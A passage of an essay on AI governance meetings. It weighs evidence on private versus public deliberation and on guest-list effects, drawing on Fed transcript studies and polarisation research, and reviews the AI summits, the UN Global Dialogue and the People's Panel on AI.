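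To weigh the benefit against the cost, Hansen and colleagues measured whether the topics a member raised turned up later in other people's remarks. After 1993, newcomers' topics better predicted what their colleagues, and Greenspan in particular, talked about at the next meeting. Their influence on Greenspan rose by about 2% to 12%, depending on the measure. The researchers took this as a sign that better preparation more than made up for the conformity. A newcomer who copied the group's usual topics could also score well on this test, but newcomers gained influence within single meetings too, where their opening remarks had become less like everyone else's.

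Hansen and his colleagues acknowledge that none of this proves the committee made better decisions. Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello (2026), in *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making*, tried to measure the quality of decisions directly, using 5,570 recommendations from 347 meetings between 1970 and 2008. They too found that disagreement with the chairman fell after 1993, by about ten percentage points among governors, who had previously disagreed 29% of the time, and by about four points among regional presidents.

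They then estimated how often members recommended the right policy, meaning tight money in a boom and easy money in a recession. In their model, publication made correct recommendations more likely overall and in recessions, but less likely in booms. Members who habitually favoured high or low rates held back those leanings to look competent and unbiased, so some of the lost disagreement may have had little value. The result depends on the model because nobody can directly observe which recommendation was right or why members recommended what they did.

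These studies support a fairly modest version of the candour argument. Publication, even with a five-year delay, probably made the Fed's discussions stiffer. The studies give much less support to the claim that secrecy made the committee wiser, and the two that try to measure the overall effect suggest the opposite.

### Moving the argument to another room

Greenspan had also predicted that members would start to settle matters one to one before the meeting and arrive with fixed positions. In a theory of this behaviour by Swank and colleagues, experts who want to look competent prefer to hide their disagreements, so they hold the real discussion before the meeting if the public can read what is said in it.

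In a memoir that Hansen and his colleagues quote, Laurence Meyer, a Federal Reserve governor from 1996 to 2002, wrote that Greenspan used to visit governors privately before meetings. He said the governors later began talking the day before, without the regional presidents, in a "much truer give-and-take" than the official session. Calomiris (2020) reports that governors cast only four of the 76 dissenting votes from 1994 to 2013, and thinks members negotiated embarrassing disagreements elsewhere. But Hansen and his colleagues found their results became stronger when they left out the governors, so private conversations in Washington cannot explain all the changes in the official discussions.

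This limits what people could learn from a transcript of an AI meeting. In New Orleans, workshops had already produced much of the declaration, so a full record of the final session might have shown little except guests approving it.

The theory does not support secrecy either, because it also explains why a closed group might agree too readily. Suppose three advisers are supposed to endorse a policy only if all three privately judge it sound. Competent advisers always judge correctly and incompetent ones guess. The public sees only the decision, and initially thinks each adviser has a 50% chance of being competent and the policy has a 50% chance of being sound. If the advisers endorse the policy, the public can infer that all three agreed. Since competent people agree more often than people who guess, the public's estimate of each adviser's competence rises to 64%. If they do not endorse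 it, the estimate falls to 46%.

Advisers who care enough about their reputations will therefore be tempted to endorse the policy when only two of them believe in it. Swank and colleagues wrote about interest rates, but the organisers and guests of an AI meeting may feel the same temptation, because a consensus document makes them look more successful than an honest report of deadlock.

### What happens when like-minded people talk

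In 2005, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein and his colleagues David Schkade and Reid Hastie studied a different danger in Colorado. They recruited 63 people from Boulder, which is mostly liberal, and Colorado Springs, which is mostly conservative, and screened them to make sure they fitted their city's reputation. Ten small groups, each from a single city, discussed whether the United States should join a treaty on global warming, whether it should have affirmative action, and whether same-sex couples should be able to enter civil unions. Each person gave their opinions anonymously on a ten-point scale before and after the discussion.

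The Boulder groups became more liberal on all three questions and the Colorado Springs groups more conservative. The largest shift was on the climate treaty, where people in Colorado Springs started near the middle of the scale and moved roughly two points towards opposition. Opinions became more alike within most groups and further apart between the two cities. People gave their final answers anonymously, so they were not just pretending to agree.

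Psychologists have found this effect, called group polarisation, since the 1960s, and usually give two reasons for it. If most members lean one way, most of the arguments they hear will favour that side, including some that are new to them. People also like to be seen as holding the group's values at least as firmly as everyone else, so they move a little further when they learn where the others stand.

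The Colorado study was small and had no politically mixed groups for comparison. Later research shows that polarisation is common but avoidable. Robert Luskin, James Fishkin and colleagues reported in 2022 on 21 "deliberative polls", in which organisers recruit a broad sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing materials and assign them at random to moderated groups. Across 2,601 combinations of a group and an issue, they found that polarisation was neither routine nor strong.

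Those groups were mixed, but like-minded groups do not always polarise either. In a Finnish experiment that Kimmo Grönlund and colleagues published in 2015, opponents of immigration became more favourable to it after discussing it among themselves with balanced information and a trained moderator. A second Finnish team, led by Kim Strandberg, reported in 2019 that like-minded groups polarised when they talked freely but not when they had a moderator and rules for discussion. So a host who gathers people with similar opinions can reduce the risk of polarisation by giving them good opposing material and having an outsider run the discussion.

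### Privacy and the guest list

The Fed studies are about privacy, since the law fixed who belonged to the committee and only the audience changed. The groups in the Colorado experiment had no outside audience and polarised because of who was in them, so that experiment is about membership. None of this research shows that private meetings in general are good or bad.

The dispute about AI meetings often confuses who is invited with whether the discussion is private. Critics who object to the guest list and defenders who argue for candour can both be right, because guests can speak freely whoever they are. *Secret Government* (2021), a philosophical defence of closed deliberation by legislators, treats the two issues separately. It argues that representatives deliberate best behind closed doors, but only if they remain accountable to outsiders and the participants are selected in a particular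 way.

The two choices also affect each other, as the table shows with examples from AI.

| | Guests who largely agree | Guests who disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Private | Few disagreements for privacy to protect, and a risk of polarisation (Summit on Existential Security, 2026) | Easier to make concessions and admit doubts (New Orleans, 2026) |
| Public | Outsiders can supply missing objections, but guests may play to supporters (a campaign rally) | Speakers must appeal to general reasons, but may find it hard to back down (a Senate hearing) |

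Privacy is most useful when the guests have real disagreements, because only then do they have something awkward to say to one another. When they already agree, it is least useful and most risky, because they are unlikely to notice a missing argument and outsiders can't point it out. The summit's guests did disagree about resources and about when AGI would arrive, so the summit fits its place in the table only loosely.

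### How far this applies to AI meetings

No one appears to have directly studied whether privacy changes what people say at AI meetings. Rasky studied who took part in the Canadian workshops, and the 2026 summit's survey collected guests' opinions before they met. Most of the evidence from the AI field is participants' recollections, and a guest who found a private meeting frank cannot know what the same people would have said in public.

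The Fed is an imperfect substitute for AI meetings. Its committee members have a legal duty to set interest rates, and they meet about eight times a year whether or not they like the publicity. Guests at an AI meeting can stay away, so a promise to publish might drive away some of the best-informed ones, and the Fed data cannot measure that loss. Publication could also have a much stronger effect on an AI company's employee whose job is at stake than on Fed committee members, who mainly risked looking foolish.

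The Fed researchers also measured disagreement with a powerful chairman, who heard every word both before and after 1993. *How the Fed Makes Decisions* (University of Texas, 2025) attributes the committee's normally united front largely to the chair's unusual power. At an AI meeting, a host who awards grants may have a similar influence, whether or not the meeting is private.

### What delayed publication could offer

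The Fed's five-year delay in publishing transcripts is one compromise between secrecy and openness. Gardner and Woolley judged it long enough to protect the committee's discussions. But Hansen and his colleagues found that conformity developed under the same delay, so waiting five years does not prevent it.

The Bank of England adopted a more selective approach after a 2014 review of its transparency by Kevin Warsh, a former Fed governor. Schonhardt-Bailey (2014), in *Why Too Much Transparency is a Bad Thing*, describes the review as an attempt to balance the demand for openness with the need for genuine deliberation. At the time, the bank's interest-rate committee met over two days. Members debated freely on the first day and read prepared statements on the second. In 2015 the bank committed to publishing transcripts of only the second day, after a delay of eight years. Hansen and his colleagues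 favour this arrangement because it encourages preparation without putting the free debate on record.

An AI meeting could copy it fairly easily. Guests would discuss a draft in private, then each give a prepared statement of what they accept, what they reject and why, and the host would publish the statements later. Readers of the Asilomar principles could then have seen every guest's reservations, including Patrick Lin's and Dan Weld's, instead of depending on two interviews. If the organisers in Puerto Rico had adopted the Fed's fuller policy, outsiders could have read in 2020 what the guests said in the breakout sessions and checked whether anyone had objected to the research priorities.

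Five years is a long time in AI, though. The transcript of a discussion from late 2021, before ChatGPT's release, would be coming out only now. Publishing after one or two years would be more useful to lawmakers, but it would expose guests who still worked for the same employer.

Hosts also have no legal duty to keep a record. A private organisation could promise a transcript and then lose it, unless it gave the recording to a university or national archive. Guests might not trust the arrangement either, especially if they work for competing companies and fear that plaintiffs in an antitrust case could demand the recording early. The Fed's members, by contrast, had thought that their words had not been preserved. The archive would have to remove dangerous technical details, as the Fed removes some confidential information from its transcripts.

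An organiser could test much of this at a single meeting. They could divide the guests at random into discussion groups, tell half the groups that their transcripts will be published in two years and the rest that nobody is recording them, and ask everyone for anonymous opinions before and afterwards. They could also make some groups mixed in opinion and others like-minded, to separate the effect of privacy from the effect of the guest list. The results from 90 guests would be rough, but several organisers could use the same design and combine their data.

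## What wider and more open meetings have achieved

Critics of the Bletchley summit argued that a wider guest list would improve decisions, while defenders of small meetings feared it would make them vaguer. Four later meetings provide some evidence: the summits in Seoul (May 2024), Paris (February 2025) and New Delhi (February 2026), and a United Nations conference in Geneva in July 2026 that was open to every member state.

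### Seoul: fewer guests and firmer promises

The first summit after Bletchley was smaller. The UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) lists 50 governments and organisations, compared with 120 at Bletchley. Nine of the 50 were academic or civil society bodies and 18 were companies or industry bodies, whereas at Bletchley academics and campaigners slightly outnumbered industry. Neither summit's list includes a trade union.

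The Seoul summit nevertheless produced the most specific promises of the series. Sixteen AI companies agreed to look for dangerous behaviour in their models and to protect the models from theft. According to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, they also promised that before the Paris summit they would publish their plans for handling severe risks. They said they would not develop or release a system if they could not reduce its risks enough. More than two dozen governments agreed to work out shared thresholds for the risks of the most advanced models.

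Outsiders can check some of the Seoul summit's results. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reports that four more companies later signed the Seoul commitments, and that 12 companies had published safety policies by December 2025. Samsung, one of the original signatories, was not among the 12. The summit was not the only cause of these policies, because several companies had begun to publish them in September 2023, before the Bletchley summit. The commitments are voluntary and set no penalty for a company that breaks them.

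The day before the 2024 Seoul summit, six Korean organisations objected to how their government was running it. In the *Statement of Korean Civil Society on the 2024 AI Seoul Summit* (2024), released by the lawyers' association Minbyun, they complained that the organisers had neither made clear who would take part nor invited groups critical of South Korea's own AI policies. They wanted a forum in which all countries could participate equally, rather than an "elite club of a few developed countries".

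In Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit review*, the Ada Lovelace Institute, which did have a place, said the shortage of unions and civil society groups had "not necessarily been remedied" since Bletchley. The Future of Life Institute's representative praised the summits as the only international forum where safety dominated the agenda.

### Paris and New Delhi: more guests, but not more authors

More than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries attended the Paris summit, according to *AI Action Summit*, an encyclopaedia article. The summit's five themes were public services, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust, and global governance.

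Konstantinos Komaitis, in DFRLab's *At the AI Action Summit, bragging rights for hosts but limited opportunities* (2025), reported that civil society organisations still found it extremely difficult to take part in the Paris summit. Governments met behind closed doors on the second day, and nobody else contributed to the final statement. A week earlier, the news site Transformer had leaked a draft, which several experts condemned for ignoring catastrophic risks. Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* reports that the final text was identical. The summit therefore provides little evidence about whether wider participation improves or dilutes a text, because the extra participants had no part in writing it.

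France's AI Action Summit disappointed people worried about catastrophic risk. The organisers moved an international report on AI safety, prepared by a hundred scientists, to a side event. *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, adds that the programme had no session for companies to report on the promises they had made in Seoul. The Future of Life Institute urged countries not to sign the summit's statement, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*. Sixty countries signed anyway, but the United States and Britain did not. The British government said that the text was not clear enough about global governance and avoided harder questions about national security.

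Critics of the industry were unhappy too. AlgorithmWatch's *AI Action Summit in Paris* said the summit had missed a chance to challenge the "bigger-is-better" mentality of the large technology companies. Rebecca Finlay, who runs the non-profit Partnership on AI, gave the best defence. She told Axios (*"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit*, 2025) that the right people were there and having the right conversations, even if the official results showed little progress. She may be right, since some side events dealt with loss of human control over AI, but it is hard to check what came of those conversations.

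The New Delhi summit was larger again, and industry was more prominent. In the opinion piece *Has Big Tech hijacked the AI summits?*, Nadesalingam estimates that about 150 academics attended, compared with many hundreds of people from industry. India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, held a roundtable with chief executives but no equivalent event for universities. The agenda had seven parts, including inclusion and economic growth.

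Safety was still on the programme. Digital Watch's *From Technical Safety to Societal Impact* describes a session at which researchers, activists and company representatives discussed safety as a social and political problem. Several civil society guests at Bletchley had asked for that approach.

### Size or government policy

Nadesalingam argues that the summits have come to resemble a "high-end trade fair", where companies lobby governments to adopt more AI. Growth might cause this, because a large event has room for exhibition stands, and a technology company can afford to send more people than a university or a charity can.

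But the guest lists don't fit this explanation well. Industry bodies already outnumbered academic and civil society ones by two to one in Seoul, the smallest summit of the series. The G7 lunch at Évian in 2026 was smaller still, and the only outside guests reported were company leaders. Limiting a meeting's size does not keep companies out, because organisers with few places often give them to the people they consider most powerful.

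Safety moved down the agenda at the Paris summit more because government policy had changed than because the summit was large. Donald Trump returned to the White House three weeks before the summit, and his vice-president, JD Vance, went there to argue for faster development. President Macron wanted to promote French companies and present France as an alternative to American and Chinese leadership in AI. France committed $112 billion to AI at the summit. The summit's chief organiser, Anne Bouverot, had dismissed existential risks as "science fiction". A host with these aims would probably have given safety less priority at a small summit too.

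At a Washington meeting about supply chains in June 2026, which was not a trade fair, the United States and 34 other countries signed a statement in favour of rapid growth in AI. The following month China held its World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, a trade fair with more than 300 product launches announced, and 29 countries signed an agreement there to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization. Some participants in a discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues thought this was mostly for show, but it does suggest that governments can still sign agreements they want at a trade fair.

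The small number of companies may still have helped secure the promises made in Seoul, since officials can negotiate a detailed text with 16 companies more easily than with several hundred. RUSI's commentary describes a proposal to split future summits into two tracks, one on governing the most advanced models and another, with more participants, on using AI in the public interest. This would protect time for safety, but it could also limit unions and poorer countries to the larger track and exclude them from government discussions of the most powerful systems, the position they complained about at Bletchley.

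### Geneva: a meeting open to every country

The first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Tanner and colleagues write that all 193 member states took part, but according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, delegations from 163 countries attended.

That was still a large change. The UN had found in 2024 that 118 of its 193 members had joined none of seven earlier AI initiatives. If all 163 delegations in Geneva came from member states, the other 75 members could account for at most 75 of them, so at least 88 of the 118 countries attended, or nearly three-quarters.

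CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that more than 3,000 people took part, from governments and over 1,000 organisations. Organisations had to register and be accredited, and CADE's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting* explains that nobody could attend purely as a private individual. Anyone could watch online.

Outsiders also had a say before the agenda was final, which campaigners had lacked at Bletchley. The Dialogue's co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, consulted for six months on what it should discuss and how it should work, and received more than 1,500 written submissions. More than half of these came from Asia and Africa, and civil society sent more than any other group, according to *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026).

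The submissions are mixed evidence for the fear that new participants will crowd out safety. Governments ranked capacity-building first, which means helping countries develop and manage AI themselves, while most other groups ranked safety first. But "safety" in these answers could equally mean protecting children from chatbots or keeping control of very advanced systems.

The meeting produced no binding commitments. The co-chairs' summary, reproduced in the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, identifies four areas of emerging agreement:

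- AI holds great promise, provided that countries weigh it against the risks and build their own capacity.
- Gaps in computing power, data and skills decide which countries benefit.
- Human rights, and children in particular, need protection throughout an AI system's life.
- No single government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

None of the four is about the dangers of the most capable models, although "safe, secure and trustworthy AI" was one of the Dialogue's main themes. Hardly any government would object to the list, which is worded as generally as the Asilomar principles.

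Civil society groups welcomed the Dialogue, but five coalitions reported in the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026) that opportunities for direct exchange with governments were limited and that women and Indigenous Peoples had too little representation. The coalitions asked the UN to help participants from the Global South get visas and to give at least two weeks' notice of changes to panels.

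Aneja and Gupta's more basic criticism was that the UN has no power to turn such discussions into obligations. They also noted that speakers largely avoided the use of AI in war and domestic surveillance, subjects on which many of the governments present would have had to defend their own conduct. The United States sent a White House adviser, who spoke in favour of adoption and economic growth, but it did not take a leading part. Aneja and Gupta describe it as absent or on the margins, which understates its involvement.

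Several participants in the discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues were fairly positive about the Geneva meeting, and more than one thought it had given governments in the Global South their first real chance to shape AI governance. Others found the talk abstract. The UN's members have so far authorised only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

### The People's Panel on AI

Even in Geneva, the speakers represented governments or organisations. A small experiment in London during the Bletchley summit instead asked ordinary people to judge what the experts were saying.

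Connected by Data, which had helped to coordinate the open letter against the summit, set up the People's Panel on AI in six weeks. The Sortition Foundation, which specialises in choosing people by lot, wrote to people who had signed up for such invitations, and more than 490 expressed interest. It drew 12 at random, using quotas to vary the group by age, sex, ethnicity, region and familiarity with AI (Davies, 2023, *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 1*). Eleven took part, including retired engineers, carers, civil servants and tearoom owners.

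The quotas could not remove every selection effect. Everyone in the draw had joined a list and then volunteered, so the panel's members were probably more interested in public affairs than the average person. Eleven people are also too few to show what the British public thinks. Unlike an opinion poll, a panel like this can show what a varied group of people concludes after time to learn and argue.

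The members had a two-hour introduction online and then spent four days in London. They tried AI tools and attended the AI Fringe, a series of public events held alongside the summit. They also watched recordings of the summit's closing session, in which working groups reported their conclusions. According to Connected by Data's *People’s Panel on AI Bulletin 4* (2023), they questioned a government official and three outside experts, one of whom was Jack Stilgoe, the critic of expert self-regulation. The bulletin lists nobody from an AI company among the four, although people from industry spoke at the Fringe.

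On the last day the panel made seven recommendations:

1. A global governing body for AI that includes citizens, impartial experts and governments, with a role for the Global South.
2. A British system of governance that puts citizens at the centre of decisions.
3. Public education about AI's risks and opportunities.
4. Training for people whose work changes because of AI, perhaps with money from employers.
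5. A continuing national conversation, with a future role for the panel.
6. Cooperation on a vision of AI that meets human needs.
7. Openness from everyone involved, for example through a "black box" recorder for AI models that investigators could examine after something went wrong.

Three of the seven are mainly about giving citizens a larger role, which was also the organiser's cause. The members may have reached this view on their own, since people who have just enjoyed being consulted tend to want more of it. But a panel set up by an AI company might have ranked something else first.

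The panel's comments on the week's events are more revealing, because members asked for more on both present and catastrophic harms, which matches neither camp's agenda. In *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5* (Davies, 2023), members say they were glad that the Bletchley declaration recognised the importance of AI safety. They wanted to hear more about climate change, the power of technologists and the harm that social media already does. They also wanted practical safeguards against AI as a possible weapon of mass destruction.

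Tennison and Davies report in *Let's give people power over AI* that many members were afraid of AI at first but became more hopeful as they learned about its limits. Members discovered, for example, that ChatGPT could not tell them the day's weather. Chatbots can now look this up, so part of that reassurance no longer holds. A panel that meets once can only give its opinion on the technology available at the time, which is a good argument for the fifth recommendation.

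### What became of the recommendations

The panel presented its conclusions to an audience that included Google, Mozilla and the trade association techUK. techUK's deputy chief executive, Antony Walker, said there had not been enough in the debate "from the people". Two members opened a techUK conference the following month. Most of the others kept meeting online every month, which the organisers had not planned for. In its *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 7* (2024), Connected by Data promised support only until the end of March 2024 and appealed for sponsors.

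A successor began that summer. The year-long research programme Public Voices in AI recruited six people who had taken part in public discussions of AI before, and in November 2024 they commented on early designs for a new government digital service (Connected by Data, *Public Voices in AI*). Officials therefore listened to a citizens' panel, but only about one project, and a year after Bletchley. Connected by Data reports no government decision that changed because of the original seven recommendations. In March 2024 it still listed getting policymakers to take them seriously as one of the next challenges (Connected by Data (2024)).

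When Belgium held the presidency of the Council of the EU in early 2024, its government invited 60 randomly selected citizens to discuss AI over three weekends. They produced nine messages, according to Connected by Data's *Belgian Citizens' Panel on AI* (2024). A panel in a government's own programme has a better chance of reaching ministers than one that a campaign group runs outside a summit, but it still cannot make them act.

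The main objection to public engagement is that it can become a substitute for power. A government can publicly thank a citizens' panel and then do what it had already decided to do. It may even benefit from the panel, because it can now say that it consulted the public. The members of the People's Panel compared themselves to a jury, but a government doesn't have to follow a panel's recommendations the way a court has to act on a jury's verdict.

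There is some evidence that governments treat comments on AI this way. Researchers at George Washington University compared public consultations in the United States, Australia and Colombia. They found that fewer than 1% of citizens took part and that officials rarely showed whether the comments had changed anything (*New Study Shows Public Feedback On AI Is Highly Overlooked By Policymakers*, 2025).

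Connected by Data, which organised the People's Panel, accepts that a one-off panel may give the public a voice without making it a decision-maker. It also suspects that people who call AI too complicated for the public sometimes just don't want to give up power. Tennison and Davies put more hope in unions, patients' associations and school governing boards, which can act collectively when an organisation refuses to listen. For example, a union can bargain over software that sets its members' shifts, while a panel can only make recommendations about it.

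Advice can matter when a government is ready to use it. Connected by Data points to citizens' assemblies that have helped to shape abortion law and drug policy. A simple test of a consultation's seriousness is whether the government promised beforehand to respond publicly to every recommendation and explain any it rejected.

### Partial remedies and their costs

An organiser who cannot or will not open a meeting to everyone can still answer some of the critics.

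The easiest remedy is to publish the guest list and the names of the funders. This answers the suspicion of capture and lets readers judge how far the choice of guests shaped the opinions expressed. ITU says it published the names of those it invited to a lunch for 200 at its 2025 governance meeting. The discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarised took place under the Chatham House Rule, but Brookings published an account of the arguments and disclosed that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft are among its donors. Some people may stay away if names are published, or ask to be left off the list, as some guests did at the effective altruism movement's 2023 forum. A list of organisations, like the one for Seoul, deters fewer guests but does not show how many people each organisation sent.

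Inviting known critics answers the charge that a network's members listen only to each other. The hosts at Bletchley and Seoul both did this to some extent, and the critics they invited went on criticising, which is a drawback only for a host who wanted an endorsement. The greater danger is that a host will invite other people's critics and leave out its own. The South Korean government gave places to foreign groups that had criticised Bletchley, while Korean groups that opposed its own policies said they received no invitation. Critics also take a risk, because their names on a list can make a meeting look more balanced than it was.

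Organisers can also open the draft to comment. This partly answers the democratic objection, because outsiders can propose what the guests overlooked. The Geneva consultations invited comment on the agenda, but they took six months, which a government facing an urgent danger may not have. Written consultations also favour organisations with staff who can write submissions. Comments achieve nothing if the drafters ignore them, as happened with the leaked Paris statement.

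A consensus document is more accurate if it records dissent. *Perspectives from the AI Fringe*, the AI Fringe's report, has separate chapters from academia, civil society, industry and the People's Panel instead of combining their views into one text. Readers can see, for instance, that civil society wanted new legislation with real powers for regulators, and that the panel wanted penalties for companies that break the rules. They still can't see the disagreements within each group, because each chapter is a summary of what that group agreed on. Transcripts published after a delay would show more of these disagreements. Either method has a political drawback, because a minister can ignore four chapters more easily than one demand.

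Rotating the host prevents one government or institute from choosing the subject every time. The summits have moved from Britain to South Korea, France and India, and Switzerland is next. For 2027, the UN has replaced the co-chairs of its Dialogue, who came from El Salvador and Estonia, with diplomats from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea. But a new host may drop what the last one started, as France did when it left the companies' Seoul promises off the programme. The UN at least partly addresses this problem, because its scientific panel has a three-year term and reports to the Dialogue regardless of who chairs it.
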